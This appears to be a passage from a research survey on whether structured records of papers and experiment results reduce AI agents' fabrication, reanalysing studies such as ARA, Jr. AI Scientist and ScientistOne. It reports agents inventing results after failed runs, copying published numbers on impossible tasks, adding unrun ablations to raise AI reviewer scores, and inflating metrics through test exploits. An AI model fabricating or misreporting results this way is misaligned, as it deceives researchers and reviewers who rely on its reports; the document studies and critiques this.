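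Adding more statements often made a larger difference. Sidecars with 15–25 statements raised the accuracy of medium and strong models by 13–60 points on most of the papers tested. But Yu and Wang wrote the extra statements to address questions that the shorter sidecars didn't cover, so some gain was almost guaranteed. The whole study has a similar problem. Claude Opus wrote both the questions and the sidecars, so it may have written questions about the points it had already selected for the sidecars.

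The main scoring method was also rough, because it looked for key phrases and often missed correct answers that were worded differently. When an LLM judge graded the answers instead, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 47% to 75% with the sidecar, but only from 19% to 24% with the PDF. Yu and Wang sorted 160 sidecar answers that had been marked wrong, and they report that 16.2% were "genuinely wrong" and none were hallucinations. They give no matching breakdown for the PDF answers, so this doesn't show that the sidecar reduced made-up answers.

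### Errors in the record itself

Language models wrote the records in both studies, so the records can contain errors. He, Liu and Chen (2026), in *From Prose to Properties*, turned claims from 33 compiled ARAs into automated tests against the reported results. Liu is also the first author of the ARA paper. The tests were conclusive for 40 of the 243 claims, and eight of those 40 contradicted their evidence. Two of the eight errors were in the published paper, as its authors confirmed, and four came from the ARA. These figures don't give an overall error rate, because most claims were not suitable for this kind of test.

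He and colleagues also found a table in which the compiler had swapped the headings of two metrics. An agent could read that table correctly and still report a result under the wrong metric. Since the ARA is meant to replace the paper, the agent might not have the original to check against.

Yu and Wang found a wrongly copied value in one of their own sidecars, and tested whether their automatic checker would catch such errors. They deleted a limitation from each of 15 sidecars, and the checker detected every deletion because it broke a link. When they put a wrong number into each of ten sidecars, the checker detected none of them. The choice of model for writing sidecars also matters. When four models from outside the Claude family each wrote sidecars in a single attempt, Claude Opus could answer only 23–50% of questions from those sidecars, partly because they contained invented values.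 These values were in the agent's input, where they would look like documented facts.

### The same content in different forms

*Do Agents Need a New Kind of Paper?* (2026) describes a better-controlled comparison than the ARA test. Working only from each paper's text, its researchers extracted the problem, contributions, experimental setups, measures and findings into linked records. The same model, Llama 4 Scout, answered the same questions from the full text, from passages retrieved by search, or from the structured records. The questions covered 9,849 papers from seven areas of AI.

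On a scale from 0 to 5, answers averaged 2.42 with the full text, 2.34 with the structured records and 1.96 with the retrieved passages. For questions about a paper's problem and main contribution, the records (3.22) and the full text (3.20) scored almost the same. In tasks that required several papers, the records needed 95.3% fewer tokens than the full text.

The large lead that Liu and colleagues found did not appear when the record contained nothing that the paper lacked. The comparison may be slightly unfair to the structured records, because a language model wrote the reference answers from the full text. Scores are also low in all three conditions, and a stronger model might make better use of either form. The records did beat the retrieved passages, which matters for agents that can't fit whole papers into their context. But the records and the passages contained different selections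 from each paper, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of structure either.

*Large language models for automated PRISMA 2020 adherence checking* (2025) reports a narrower experiment, in which ten models checked whether medical reviews followed PRISMA, a standard list of items such reviews should report. The models received the same list as Markdown, JSON, XML or plain text, or received no list. Accuracy was 45.2% without the list and between 78.7% and 79.7% with it, with no significant difference between the four formats. But a checklist has separate items in every format, so the experiment can't show whether breaking continuous prose into labelled parts improves accuracy.

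### When the source has no answer

To find out whether structure reduces fabrication, researchers could delete a value, such as the weight decay, from both a paper and a structured record with the same content, then ask agents for it. They would count how often agents invent a value in each condition, and separately how often agents give the value when it is present. None of the studies here did this on any scale. The 26 unanswerable questions in the ARA test come closest, but the two sets of material in that test differed in content.

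Other tests have used questions without answers but haven't varied the structure of the source. They suggest that many models respond only weakly to missing information. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), eight models answered 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science with the correct option either present or removed, and could abstain in both versions. Removing the correct option raised abstention by only 5.05 percentage points on average. Even with the correct option present, abstention ranged from 0% to 63% across models, so a high rate may reflect general caution more than an ability to notice that the answer is missing. Rejecting a set of wrong options is also a different task from leaving a cell in a results table empty.

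More capable models aren't necessarily better at abstaining. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that included questions with unknown answers, missing details or false premises. Additional training for step-by-step reasoning made models 24% worse at abstaining on average, even in mathematics and science. A carefully written prompt helped but didn't solve the problem. These models are now more than a year old, so the exact figures may no longer hold. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) also discusses earlier experiments on scientific questions, in which abstention varied with the wording of the prompt, the model and the type of question.

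The clearest example in *Knows* of a model admitting that a sidecar lacked the answer comes from a small pilot. Yu and Wang asked Claude Opus why Gordon Moore, in his 1965 paper on integrated circuits, didn't expect heat to be a fundamental barrier to packing more components onto a chip. The sidecar omitted this part of his argument. Claude Opus said the sidecar didn't discuss it and abstained, then answered correctly once it received the PDF. The prompt may explain the abstention, since it offered "abstain" and "not found" as possible answers for both the sidecar and the PDF.

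## Reproducing experiments from a structured artifact or from paper and code

Repeating a paper's experiments takes hours of coding and training, so an agent has far more chances to fabricate something than when it answers a question about the paper. Liu and colleagues also tested ARAs on this harder task. Their experiment appears to be the only one that counts fabrication separately for agents with structured input and agents with ordinary material. Agents with an ARA met somewhat more of the requirements than agents with the paper and its code. They fabricated results in one of 15 runs, compared with two of 15 for the other agents, but this difference is too small to show that structured input reduces fabrication.

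### Fifteen papers, two agents each

The experiment used 15 of the 23 PaperBench papers, all with public code. Liu and colleagues excluded the other eight because reproducing them would have needed too much computing power or specialised infrastructure. They wrote ten tasks for each paper. Each task covered one model and one method and had 5 to 15 requirements from PaperBench's expert list. The 150 tasks (50 easy, 49 medium and 51 hard) had 1,743 requirements in total. Easy tasks typically involved setting up the software or creating a model, while hard tasks included training, ablations and comparisons between methods.

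Two agents worked on each paper, both running Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the same instructions and a budget of 14 to 20 million tokens. One had only the ARA, while the other had the PDF and the original code. Each received all ten tasks at once, ordered from easy to hard, so that it could build on its earlier work. The task descriptions said what to reproduce but not how, and the researchers replaced the expected numbers with "[X]%" so that the agents couldn't repeat them.

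Claude Opus 4.6 then judged whether each agent's output met each requirement fully, partly or not at all, without knowing which material the agent had used. A partly met requirement earned half its points. Points counted double on medium tasks and triple on hard ones. For example, an agent that earned 10 out of 10 points on an easy task and 5 out of 10 on a hard one would score (10 × 1 + 5 × 3)/(10 × 1 + 10 × 3) = 62.5%, compared with 75% without weighting.

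### Higher scores, mostly from a few papers

The reported weighted score was 64.4% with the ARA and 57.4% with the paper and code. The ARA's lead grew with difficulty, from 4.9 percentage points on easy tasks (85.1% against 80.2%) to 5.6 on medium tasks (68.5% against 62.9%) and 8.5 on hard ones (54.5% against 46.0%). Liu and colleagues say this is because harder tasks depend more on settings that papers leave out.

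The scores for individual papers varied much more than the overall figures suggest. The last column of the table shows where the judge found fabrication.

| Paper (benchmark's short name) | ARA (%) | Paper and code (%) | Difference (points) | Run with fabricated results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| mechanistic-understanding | 76.2 | 55.0 | +21.2 | Paper and code |
| pinn | 92.2 | 71.0 | +21.2 | |
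| fre | 53.2 | 34.4 | +18.8 | |
| sequential-neural-score-estimation | 64.8 | 49.3 | +15.5 | |
| all-in-one | 72.8 | 60.4 | +12.4 | |
| self-composing-policies | 57.3 | 47.8 | +9.5 | |
| bbox | 49.8 | 40.8 | +9.0 | Paper and code |
| stochastic-interpolants | 86.7 | 85.3 | +1.4 | |
| sample-specific-masks | 42.7 | 42.3 | +0.4 | |
| test-time-model-adaptation | 35.1 | 35.0 | +0.1 | |
| rice | 69.9 | 71.8 | −1.9 | |
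| adaptive-pruning | 63.5 | 65.8 | −2.3 | |
| bam | 88.2 | 93.2 | −5.0 | |
| ftrl | 33.0 | 38.8 | −5.8 | |
| self-expansion | 38.2 | 48.9 | −10.7 | ARA |

These scores average 61.6% with the ARA and 56.0% without it, a lead of 5.6 points rather than the 7.0 in the headline result. Giving more weight to papers with more requirements might explain the difference, but the published table labels 64.4% and 57.4% as means. The lead still grows with difficulty when recalculated from the individual papers. However, the top three papers account for almost three quarters of the average lead, and the other 12 average a lead of only 1.9 points.

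Liu and colleagues also report that the ARA won on eight papers, tied on five and lost on two. This count appears to include *ftrl* as a win, since the text reports a 6.1-point lead for the ARA there, but the table shows a 5.8-point loss. Based on the table, the ARA won on seven papers, tied on five and lost on three.

The discrepancy affects the statistics. Liu and colleagues report p = 0.028 from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses both the direction and relative size of the differences. The same test on the table's scores gives about 0.12. They also report p = 0.039 for eight wins against two losses, but that is the value for eight wins against one loss. Eight against two gives 0.11, and seven against three gives 0.34. The ARA may well help agents reproduce experiments, but the evidence is weaker than Liu and colleagues suggest.

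In *fre*, the ARA agent rewrote the original program using a different software library, which cut its GPU memory use from 30.8 to 1.8 gigabytes, and trained 17 models. The other agent struggled to get the original code running and made only three training attempts before its budget ran out. This advantage could also reduce fabrication, because an agent that finishes its training has less reason to make up the outcome.

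The ARA agent wasn't always faster. On *rice*, it took 3.7 hours and the other agent took 9.1, with similar scores. On *bam*, the ARA agent took 6.9 hours, compared with 4.3 for the other agent, and scored lower.

### What the agents invented

In the *self-expansion* run, the agent with the ARA reported identical accuracies for every configuration it was supposed to compare. The paper gives no other details of the fabrication. It credits the blinded judge with catching it but doesn't explain how. The repetition was probably a strong clue, since different configurations rarely reach exactly the same accuracy. But a bug that evaluates the same saved model every time would also produce identical values, so distinguishing fabrication from a bug requires the code and logs.

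The two fabrications without an ARA were in *bbox* and *mechanistic-understanding*. Those agents couldn't complete the training and reported plausible values they had never computed. Plausible, varied accuracies are much harder to spot as fabricated than identical ones, so a judge may miss careful fabrications more often than clumsy ones.

Fabrication may also have affected the scores. *Mechanistic-understanding* is one of the ARA's two largest wins, and on its medium tasks the ARA agent scored 88.3%, against 36.7% for the agent given the paper and code. If the judge gave no credit for the invented values, part of that lead reflects one agent's failed training run and what it did afterwards, which might have gone differently in a second run.

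### One case against two

Liu and colleagues conclude from these counts that structured artifacts reduce invented results but don't eliminate them. The counts support the claim that some invented results remain, but not the claim that structured artifacts reduce them.

The observed fabrication rate was half as high with the ARA (1 of 15 runs, or 6.7%) as without it (2 of 15, or 13.3%). But 15 runs per condition are too few to estimate the underlying rates precisely. The exact 95% interval, the range of rates reasonably compatible with the count, is 0.2% to 32% with the ARA and 1.7% to 40% without it. The ARA could have cut fabrication by far more than half, had no effect, or made it more common.

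Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven arising by chance if the material made no difference. Here p = 1, because three cases can't divide between two equal groups more evenly than two and one. Even if all three had occurred without the ARA, p would be 0.22. With 15 runs in each group, it would have taken at least five fabrications to reach the usual 0.05 threshold, and five would have been enough only if all were in the same group.

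Detecting a fall from 13.3% to 6.7% with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the fall is real, requires about 314 runs per group. The usual formula is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. With 15 papers, this means about 21 runs per paper in each group, and up to 9 to 13 billion tokens in total at the original budgets. Repeated runs on the same paper may also share the same difficulties, in which case the experiment would need even more of them.

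An experiment could use fewer runs if it chose tasks that provoke fabrication, such as training jobs that can't finish. If 40% of agents with ordinary material invented results, about 79 runs per group would be enough to detect a fall to 20%. But this would measure how agents respond to failure, not how often they fabricate in normal work.

The count is also per run, and each run covered ten tasks and could contain many reported values. The ARA could therefore have changed the number of invented values without changing the number of runs that contained any.

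### More than the format changed

Even a much larger difference wouldn't show that the structure caused it. As in the question test, the compiler had seen PaperBench's expert requirements, and here the judge graded the agents against requirements from the same list. This probably raised the scores. The extra settings might also have reduced fabrication regardless of their format.

The researchers could also improve an ARA after seeing an agent struggle with it, but they couldn't change the published papers. According to the project's log, an agent completed one of ten tasks with a version of the *self-expansion* ARA that contained pseudocode, and all ten with a second version that contained real code. The log doesn't link the fabricated accuracies to either version. After the loss on *bam*, the log includes a proposal to move some settings that were hard to find in the evidence folder and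 run the test again. The published table still contains the original *bam* scores, so any rerun apparently didn't replace them.

Some results changed considerably during the project. An early trial on *sequential-neural-score-estimation* gave 74% with the ARA and about 14% without it, compared with 64.8% and 49.3% in the final table. The tasks or materials may have changed, but one published run per agent and paper is not enough to separate the effect of the material from ordinary variation.

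The fabrication count depends entirely on one judge. If the judge missed a single case among the ARA runs, the two groups would have equal counts. Alfaqeeh and colleagues point out that evidence about agents' unreliable reports comes almost entirely from expert reviews or a single LLM judge. They know of no earlier study that checked a judge's integrity verdicts claim by claim against labels from people who hadn't seen those verdicts.

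Copied results would be especially hard for the judge to catch, because an agent that copied a published accuracy and claimed to have reproduced it would look successful unless the judge traced the number to a run. The prompts masked the target numbers, but the main text lists the evidence folder, which holds the exact results, among the ARA agent's files. The appendix on the experiment doesn't mention removing the folder, and the log entry about settings buried in it suggests that it was available in at least the *bam* run. The other agent had the PDF, which also contains the results. Both agents could probably have looked up the answers, so the comparison isn't obviously unfair to either.

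### A closer test of structured and prose instructions

No independent group appears to have repeated the ARA experiment. The nearest comparison is *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer et al., 2026), which asked agents to reproduce tables from 48 social science papers. The agents received a description of the methods, the original data and empty tables to fill in, but not the paper or its code.

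For ten of the papers, the researchers compared two versions of the methods description. The structured version gave exact row and column labels, a specification for each column and the equations to estimate. The prose version was about as detailed as a good methods section. Everything else, including the empty tables, stayed the same. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4 each worked from both versions.

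The coefficients were about equally accurate with either version. The overall grades, from A to F, were about a third of a grade lower with prose, but this difference was no larger than the variation between repeated runs. When the same two agents each repeated their reproductions of 20 papers, the two estimates of a coefficient differed by more than 1.96 of the original standard errors in 25–32% of cases, a gap that would count as substantial in the original studies.

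The prose version deliberately left out some details, so the two versions differed in information as well as form. The missing details should have favoured the structured version, so the small difference suggests that structure adds little to accuracy when an agent already has a clear description and an empty, labelled table. But the comparison measured only accuracy, so structure might still affect how many values agents invent.

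*Read the Paper, Write the Code* also shows how much a result can depend on the choice of judge. Of the same 334 discrepancies between original and reproduced analyses, GPT-5.4 attributed 32.6% to the agent, while Claude Opus 4.6 attributed 44.6% to it. Attributing discrepancies is harder than spotting an invented number, but a gap that large is a reason not to rely on one judge for a count of three.

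Another paired study, *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (2026), compared Claude Code with an agent system designed for reproduction, both using Claude Sonnet 4.6. It graded the work on five criteria, including the accuracy of the results and scientific rigour, and found no significant difference on any of them in two-sided tests (the lowest p-value was 0.076, for rigour). The study compared agent systems, so it provides no evidence about input formats.

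### Hiding the published results

Liu and colleagues propose a safeguard that does depend on structure. An ARA keeps exact results in a separate evidence folder, so their planned review process can give a verifying agent the code and a description of the algorithm while withholding the results. The agent runs small versions of the main experiments, with less data and shorter training, and reports whether each result points in the claimed direction. If testing a claim would take more computing than the budget allows, the agent marks it as unverified. This rule may be as useful as hiding the results, because it gives the agent an acceptable answer when it can't finish.

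Hiding one folder doesn't hide all the results, though, because the format also puts the paper's abstract in the index file, and abstracts often state the main results. The index of the ARA for Liu and colleagues' own paper includes the figures 64.4% and 57.4%. The verifying agent must also know the direction of the claim it is checking. If the claim is that the new method is more accurate, the agent can answer "yes" without running anything.

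*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes a failed attempt to hide results from a reviewer. The prompt left out all figures and included a request for an independent calculation, but it also listed two files that contained those figures. The reviewer's agreement with an earlier, fully informed review therefore could not count as independent confirmation.

Kohler and colleagues withheld the results from their agents because agents in early versions of the system could see them and often copied them directly. The final version emptied every cell in the tables and checked the table descriptions for numerals. Because the original papers and code were still on the same computer, the researchers also searched each agent's activity log for forbidden files and web addresses. They inspected the serious suspected cases by hand and repeated any run in which results had leaked.

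Another experiment tested how seeing the published answers affects an agent. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code (with Claude Opus 4.6) and Codex (with GPT-5.3-Codex) 221 tasks from 54 papers. Ten of the tasks were missing data or code, so the correct answer was that the result couldn't be reproduced. Each agent attempted every task three times with only the data and code, and three times with the paper's PDF as well.

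| Measure | Claude Code, without PDF | Claude Code, with PDF | Codex, without PDF | Codex, with PDF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct on all tasks (%) | 93.4 | 94.5 | 62.1 | 65.4 |
| Correct on the ten impossible tasks (%) | 100 | 63.3 | 100 | 90.0 |

Without the PDF, both agents recognised every impossible task. With it, Claude Code gave incorrect answers in 11 of 30 attempts and Codex in 3 of 30. The researchers report that the agents tended to copy the expected number from the paper instead of saying they couldn't run the analysis. A number copied this way counts as a fabricated result.

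The percentages are uncertain because there were only ten tasks, and the experiment varied whether the agent had the paper, not how the paper was structured. Still, the change for Claude Code was large, and it is more direct evidence for withholding results than the ARA experiment. It also complicates the idea that filling gaps in the source reduces fabrication, because here the paper supplied a believable answer to a task that had no answer.

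The PDF did help with the other tasks. For example, the share of papers on which Codex failed to produce an answer fell from 27.0% to 5.6%, perhaps because the paper explained how the files fitted together. A format that separates methods from results could in principle keep this benefit while hiding the answers. Testing this would require a third group of agents that received a description of the methods but no results.

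A successful reproduction is also harder to interpret when the agent can see the published results. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked agents to reproduce 72 coefficients from a study of immigration and support for social policy. Codex matched 1.1% of them exactly when given only the methods, and 39.4% when also given the model specification and published results. In the second condition, two of five runs matched at least 95.8%, while others matched almost none.

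The researchers think the successful runs may have recovered the original statistical routine and its rounding. But copying the published table, or adjusting the analysis until it matched, could produce the same pattern, and the match rate alone isn't enough to tell which happened. With the original code, both agents matched every coefficient. The code specified four choices that the paper and its supplement had left out, such as how to treat the value 999,996, which marked a missing answer about income. Without the code, the agents made different but defensible choices and got different numbers. Those numbers were real results of the analyses they ran, so better documentation would have corrected errors there without removing any fabrication.

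Agents can still invent results when the published ones are withheld. In Kohler and colleagues' main experiment, where the agents had no published values to copy, a language model searched their programs for results that were typed in rather than calculated. It did not clear 42 of 335 runs, or about 13%. Some of these may be false alarms or runs with incomplete files, so 13% isn't a reliable fabrication rate. These runs also had a lower average grade, 2.55 compared with 3.03 for the others, on a scale where A is 5 and F is 0. The lower grades are consistent with agents guessing numbers they couldn't look up, but these agents may just have struggled with harder papers.

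*Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) proposes a different safeguard. The agent keeps its own outputs separate from the material that came with the paper and records which run produced each one. A result counts as reproduced only if these records pass checks; the agent's final message isn't enough. A copied accuracy figure would have no corresponding run, even if it matched the paper exactly. But the agent keeps the records itself, so the checks still have to establish that a program produced the recorded values.

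## Agents that write from a structured record of their own results

An agent writing up its own experiments has no published answer to copy or look up. A developer can still collect the agent's results in labelled files, give those files to the agent that writes the report, and require that agent to link each number to one of them. Several systems work roughly this way, and their developers report encouraging results, but none of them measured how often the same agent invents results with and without a structured record.

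### Ablations invented for a reviewer

The most direct observation comes from *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025), which describes an agent built at the University of Tokyo that starts from a published machine-learning paper and its code and tries to improve on the paper's method. The coding agent Claude Code writes the experiments, and a separate program runs them. After the new method beats the original, the system runs ablations. Claude Code then writes the paper and revises it in response to comments from AI reviewers.

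During development, reviewers sometimes commented that the paper lacked thorough ablation studies. The writing agent often responded by adding ablations that nobody had run, and the review score went up. The reviewers had only the paper, so they couldn't tell an invented ablation from a real one.

Miyai and colleagues tried two remedies for fabrication. They instructed the agent not to invent data or results when a reviewer asked for an experiment it had no data for. They also gave it an easy-to-parse, structured summary that described each experiment's setting and outcome in detail. They found the summary particularly important, because the agent still tended to fabricate when it had the instruction but not enough correct information about the experiments.

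In the finished system, the summary consists of four files in JSON, a text format for labelled values. One file covers the original method, one covers the improved method, and two cover the ablations.

This is a developer's observation, not a controlled experiment. Miyai and colleagues don't report how many ablations the agent invented before or after either remedy, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The summary was both better organised and more detailed, so the improvement may have come from the added detail rather than the structure.

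The remedies did not eliminate fabrication. The system wrote 18 papers, six for each of three starting papers. For each starting paper, an author who knew it well checked the text, results and code of the six versions and chose the best. At least two of the three chosen papers describe experiments that never took place. These appear in secondary analyses rather than in the main results, where a reader would be more likely to notice them. For one starting paper, two rejected versions had higher automated review scores than the chosen one (6.25 and 6.50, compared with 6) but contained more invented numbers and claims.

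### Letting a program insert the numbers

A developer can also stop the language model from writing the numbers itself. In Jr. AI Scientist, a program converts the ablation summaries directly into formatted tables. Miyai and colleagues say this significantly reduced copying errors, though again they give no count. The agent still writes the text around the tables, and that text can describe an experiment that isn't in any of them.

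An older system, data-to-paper, extends the idea to numbers in the text. Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers*, built it with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Given a dataset, it chooses a hypothesis, writes and runs the analysis code, and produces a paper in about an hour. It tracks numbers as follows:

1. The system records which lines of code produced each output file, and which file each table came from.
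2. It attaches a label to every number that it gives to the model for the results section.
3. The model must link each number it writes to the matching label.
4. If the model needs a derived value, such as a difference, it writes a formula with an explanation, and a program calculates the value.
5. A rule-based check sends the text back if a number has no link or doesn't match the label it links to.
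6. If a value is missing, the model must write "[unknown]", and the system then abandons the whole run.

A reader of the finished paper can click on a number and follow it to the table, the output file and finally the lines of code.

In the photograph example, the agent could write the new method's lead as 79.2 − 78.8, and the program would print 0.4. If the agent tried to include the invented 81.0 and 81.4 in an average, the check would reject them because they have no labels. But the check would accept 80.5 − 78.8 = 1.7, which compares the new method's best run with the average of the standard runs. Both numbers are real and correctly linked, so the links prevent the fabrication but not the selective reporting.

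The "[unknown]" option lets the model answer honestly when a value is missing. Abandoning a run loses little work when the run takes an hour, but in a project that takes weeks, it would make more sense to keep the finished work and report the gap.

Ifargan and colleagues themselves checked the papers. In ten papers on two public datasets, where the system chose its own research questions, every table correctly represented the output of the analysis. Eight papers had only minor problems with wording, and two had fundamental errors. One of these drew conclusions that went beyond its correct analysis. The other's analysis was wrong and led to unfounded claims about how members of the US Congress interact on Twitter.

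The researchers also gave the system the research goals of two published medical studies. It wrote ten papers on the first, about a change in the treatment of newborns. All ten analyses were correct, but two papers misinterpreted the results. The second study compared several models for predicting how deep to place a breathing tube in a child. With the original goal, 90% of the papers contained errors. When they asked for fewer models, the error rate fell to 10–20%. In three further runs with the original goal, a person added a few one-sentence comments, and the papers were accurate.

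None of these error rates measures the effect of the links, because Ifargan and colleagues produced the papers before they added that feature. The tables were already correct, and most of the errors the team describes came from choosing the wrong analysis or misinterpreting it, which linking a number to its source wouldn't have fixed.

### Choosing the wrong number from a correct record

Jr. AI Scientist took its summary files from an earlier system, Sakana AI's AI Scientist-v2. Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues at Google Cloud (2026) later found in *ScientistOne* that AI Scientist-v2 often reported the wrong number from such files. They had it work on problems in computer systems, such as reducing the cost of moving data between cloud servers, then reran the code it submitted and compared the scores with those in its papers.

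The scores didn't match in seven of 12 papers. In four of the seven, the model that wrote the paper had received summaries from all four experimental stages and reported a score from an ablation instead of the final solution's. One paper gave 25.39, a real result from a version of the method that the system hadn't selected, when the final solution had scored 22.79.

These are misattributed results. Meng and colleagues call them cherry-picking, but in one of the four cases the paper reported a score 4.7% below the correct one, so the model may sometimes have confused the stages. They were also testing a competitor's system on tasks it wasn't designed for, after rewriting many of its instructions. But the same mix-up can happen on any task, because a writing agent that receives results from several versions of a method can pick the wrong one.

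Jr. AI Scientist's writing agent invented fewer results once it was given more real ones, but here the extra results gave the model more wrong numbers to choose from. One solution would be to give the agent all the results but have a program insert the headline score from the selected run.

### Checking each claim before the paper is finished

Meng and colleagues' own system, ScientistOne, checks claims while it writes. (akmaier, in *Closing the Loop*, calls it the Science One Framework.) A model first writes an outline and tags every factual claim with a pointer to its evidence, such as a line in the experiment log, an entry in the score file or a reference. A program confirms that the evidence exists and that the main score matches the best run. A model then looks for contradictions and exaggerations, and the system revises the outline or drops unsupported claims. These steps repeat until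 the outline stops improving.

The system then writes the paper from the outline, one section at a time. Rewording can introduce new errors, so a component called the Claim Verifier checks each claim in the draft against its evidence again. A model rewrites or removes the claims that fail. It also removes the tags, whereas data-to-paper keeps its links in the finished paper.

Across 15 papers, the verifier found 639 numerical claims, of which 627 (98.1%) matched the log line in their tag. Meng and colleagues inspected the other 12 and found at most two to four real mismatches. The rest were false alarms, including one where the verifier treated the "80" in "80GB GPU" as an experimental result.

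The pass rate is high partly because the same verifier screens the drafts. The verifier also accepts any number within 5% of the logged value, which is about 4 percentage points for the 79.2 in the photograph example. An agent could report 80.0 for the new method, cite a log line that gives 79.2, and pass, even though this would triple the method's lead. The separate check on the main score may be strict enough to catch this, but ablation results seem to depend on the 5% check.

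One of the 15 papers also contained an invented method. It described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" that used a language model to guide its search, but the submitted code followed fixed routing rules and never called a language model. A check on numbers alone would have missed this, and the Claim Verifier missed it even though it also checks descriptions of methods against the logs. Meng and colleagues add that the verifier's coverage of qualitative claims, such as calling a result "near-optimal", is still incomplete.

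In another system, one agent does the work and a second checks the evidence. *AutoResearch* (2026), by the company EvoMap, describes an evaluator that receives the hypothesis, plan, result files and criteria, but not the first agent's reasoning. A claim that doesn't pass goes back for diagnosis, revision or another run. The project can also end with the hypothesis recorded as false or inconclusive.

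On one image-search task, an audit confirmed five problems in the work of EvoMap's system and 11 to 27 in the work of other systems. These counts include problems of any kind, so they don't show how many results were invented. EvoMap carried out the audit itself. The audit also compared whole systems, so it can't show how much the separate evaluator contributed.

### How accurate are linked statements?

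Kosmos, a system from the company Edison Scientific, links statements to their sources on a much larger scale. A scientist provides a dataset and a research goal, and the system works for up to 12 hours (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, *Kosmos*, 2025). An average run includes 166 data-analysis tasks and 36 literature searches, with a separate agent handling each one. The system stores summaries of the agents' findings in a shared "structured world model", which it consults when planning further tasks. Every statement in the final reports cites either a publication or a notebook, a file containing code and its output.

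To measure accuracy, the developers took 102 statements from three reports they considered representative and asked expert scientists to judge each one. The experts couldn't see the cited code or papers. They ran their own analyses or searched the literature, and marked a statement as refuted if they reached a different result. The counts below are the ones that fit the percentages given in the paper.

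| Basis of the statement | Accurate (%) | Accurate statements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data analysis | 85.5 | 47 of 55 |
| Literature | 82.1 | 23 of 28 |
| Synthesis of the two | 57.9 | 11 of 19 |
| All | 79.4 | 81 of 102 |

This is a stricter test than ScientistOne's, because an expert had to find support for each statement without relying on the system's own files. But it tests whether the statements are true, not whether the links work. A data-analysis statement could fail because the agent invented a number, made a coding error, or used a defensible method that differed from the expert's, so the 14.5% failure rate for these statements is not a fabrication rate.

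Synthesis statements are plausibly less accurate because a notebook can support one half of such a statement and a publication the other half, but neither contains the inference that connects them. The estimate is imprecise because it is based on only 19 statements. The exact 95% interval runs from about 34% to 80%, and it would be wider if statements from the same report share mistakes.

### Telling a missing record from a false claim

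Keeping better records can also make a system look more accurate, because auditors can confirm more of its claims. An audit in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows this effect. The paper's system, XCIENTIST, stores source passages, design changes, code and experimental results as linked records. Before each stage of an experiment, it writes a contract listing the comparisons to run and the files to produce.

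Wang and colleagues compared it with three other systems on three machine-learning tasks. They classified a claim as a confirmed mismatch if it conflicted with its evidence, and as unverifiable if there weren't enough records to decide. The table shows their total counts across all tasks for claims about experimental results.

| System | Claims | Confirmed mismatches | Unverifiable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
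| XCIENTIST | 137 | 1 | 7 |
| EvoScientist | 56 | 0 | 18 |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 56 | 2 | 23 |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 59 | 4 | 11 |

About 6% of XCIENTIST's claims were mismatched or unverifiable, compared with 34% for the other three systems combined. Nearly all of this difference comes from unverifiable claims, which aren't necessarily fabricated. EvoScientist had no confirmed mismatches, so the audit doesn't show that XCIENTIST makes fewer false claims than EvoScientist does.

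Wang and colleagues say that most of the difference came from fewer unverifiable records. They also designed the audit's categories and applied them to their own system, which they had built to keep these kinds of records. The result is good evidence that XCIENTIST's work is easier to check, which is useful even if its agents fabricate results just as often.

### A log of claims that nobody has built

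Each of these systems keeps its records in its own way, so a reviewer has to learn each one separately. Yin, Du and colleagues (2026) at Argonne National Laboratory propose a common format in *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*. They point out that ordinary agent logs list every call to a model or tool but don't identify the scientific claims, so a false claim may be hard to find among hundreds of entries.

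In this design, each claim gets its own record. Suppose a draft reports a score of 87.4, but the results table gives 84.7. The log would already contain entries for the experiment and the draft. An extraction step would add a record of the claim, linked to the relevant row of the table. A checking program would then compare the two numbers and add a verdict of "unsupported", along with both values and the checker's version. A reviewer could find this claim by querying the log for all unsupported claims in the final paper.

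The system only adds to the log, so when the agent corrects a claim, the old entry stays alongside the new one. The log also records rejected candidates and failed attempts, which would help reviewers detect selective reporting. In the photograph example, a reviewer who looked up the 80.5 could see that it was the best of three completed runs and that two others had crashed. By contrast, data-to-paper's links lead only to the numbers that the paper uses.

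Yin and colleagues see their log, which records events as they happen, as the raw material for an Agent-Native Research Artifact, which is compiled at the end. They also want the log to show which entries were made during the run and which were reconstructed afterwards. An agent that fills in the history later could invent parts of it, just as it could invent a result.

Yin and colleagues propose this design but haven't built or tested a system that uses it. They suggest having reviewers assess agent-written papers with and without the log, and measuring how quickly the reviewers find unsupported claims. They also state that the format doesn't prevent fabrication and that a claim record doesn't guarantee that the claim is true. Much would depend on the extraction step, because a claim without a record would never reach the checker.

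### What a link doesn't guarantee

A working link guarantees that a value exists in a particular file. A program that compares that value with the text can catch miscopied numbers and numbers that appear nowhere in the results. The link doesn't show which run, if any, produced the value.

A link from a paper to its result file also doesn't show that the experiment was sound. One of the papers that Jr. AI Scientist extended is about recognising images of unfamiliar kinds. Its test program processes images in batches, each containing only familiar or only unfamiliar images. The agent wrote code that adjusted the scores using statistics from the whole batch. This improved the measured performance, but only because the images had been sorted in advance, which wouldn't be the case in normal use. A link to the result file would still have worked. Miyai and colleagues recognised the error because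 they knew how researchers in the field run this test.

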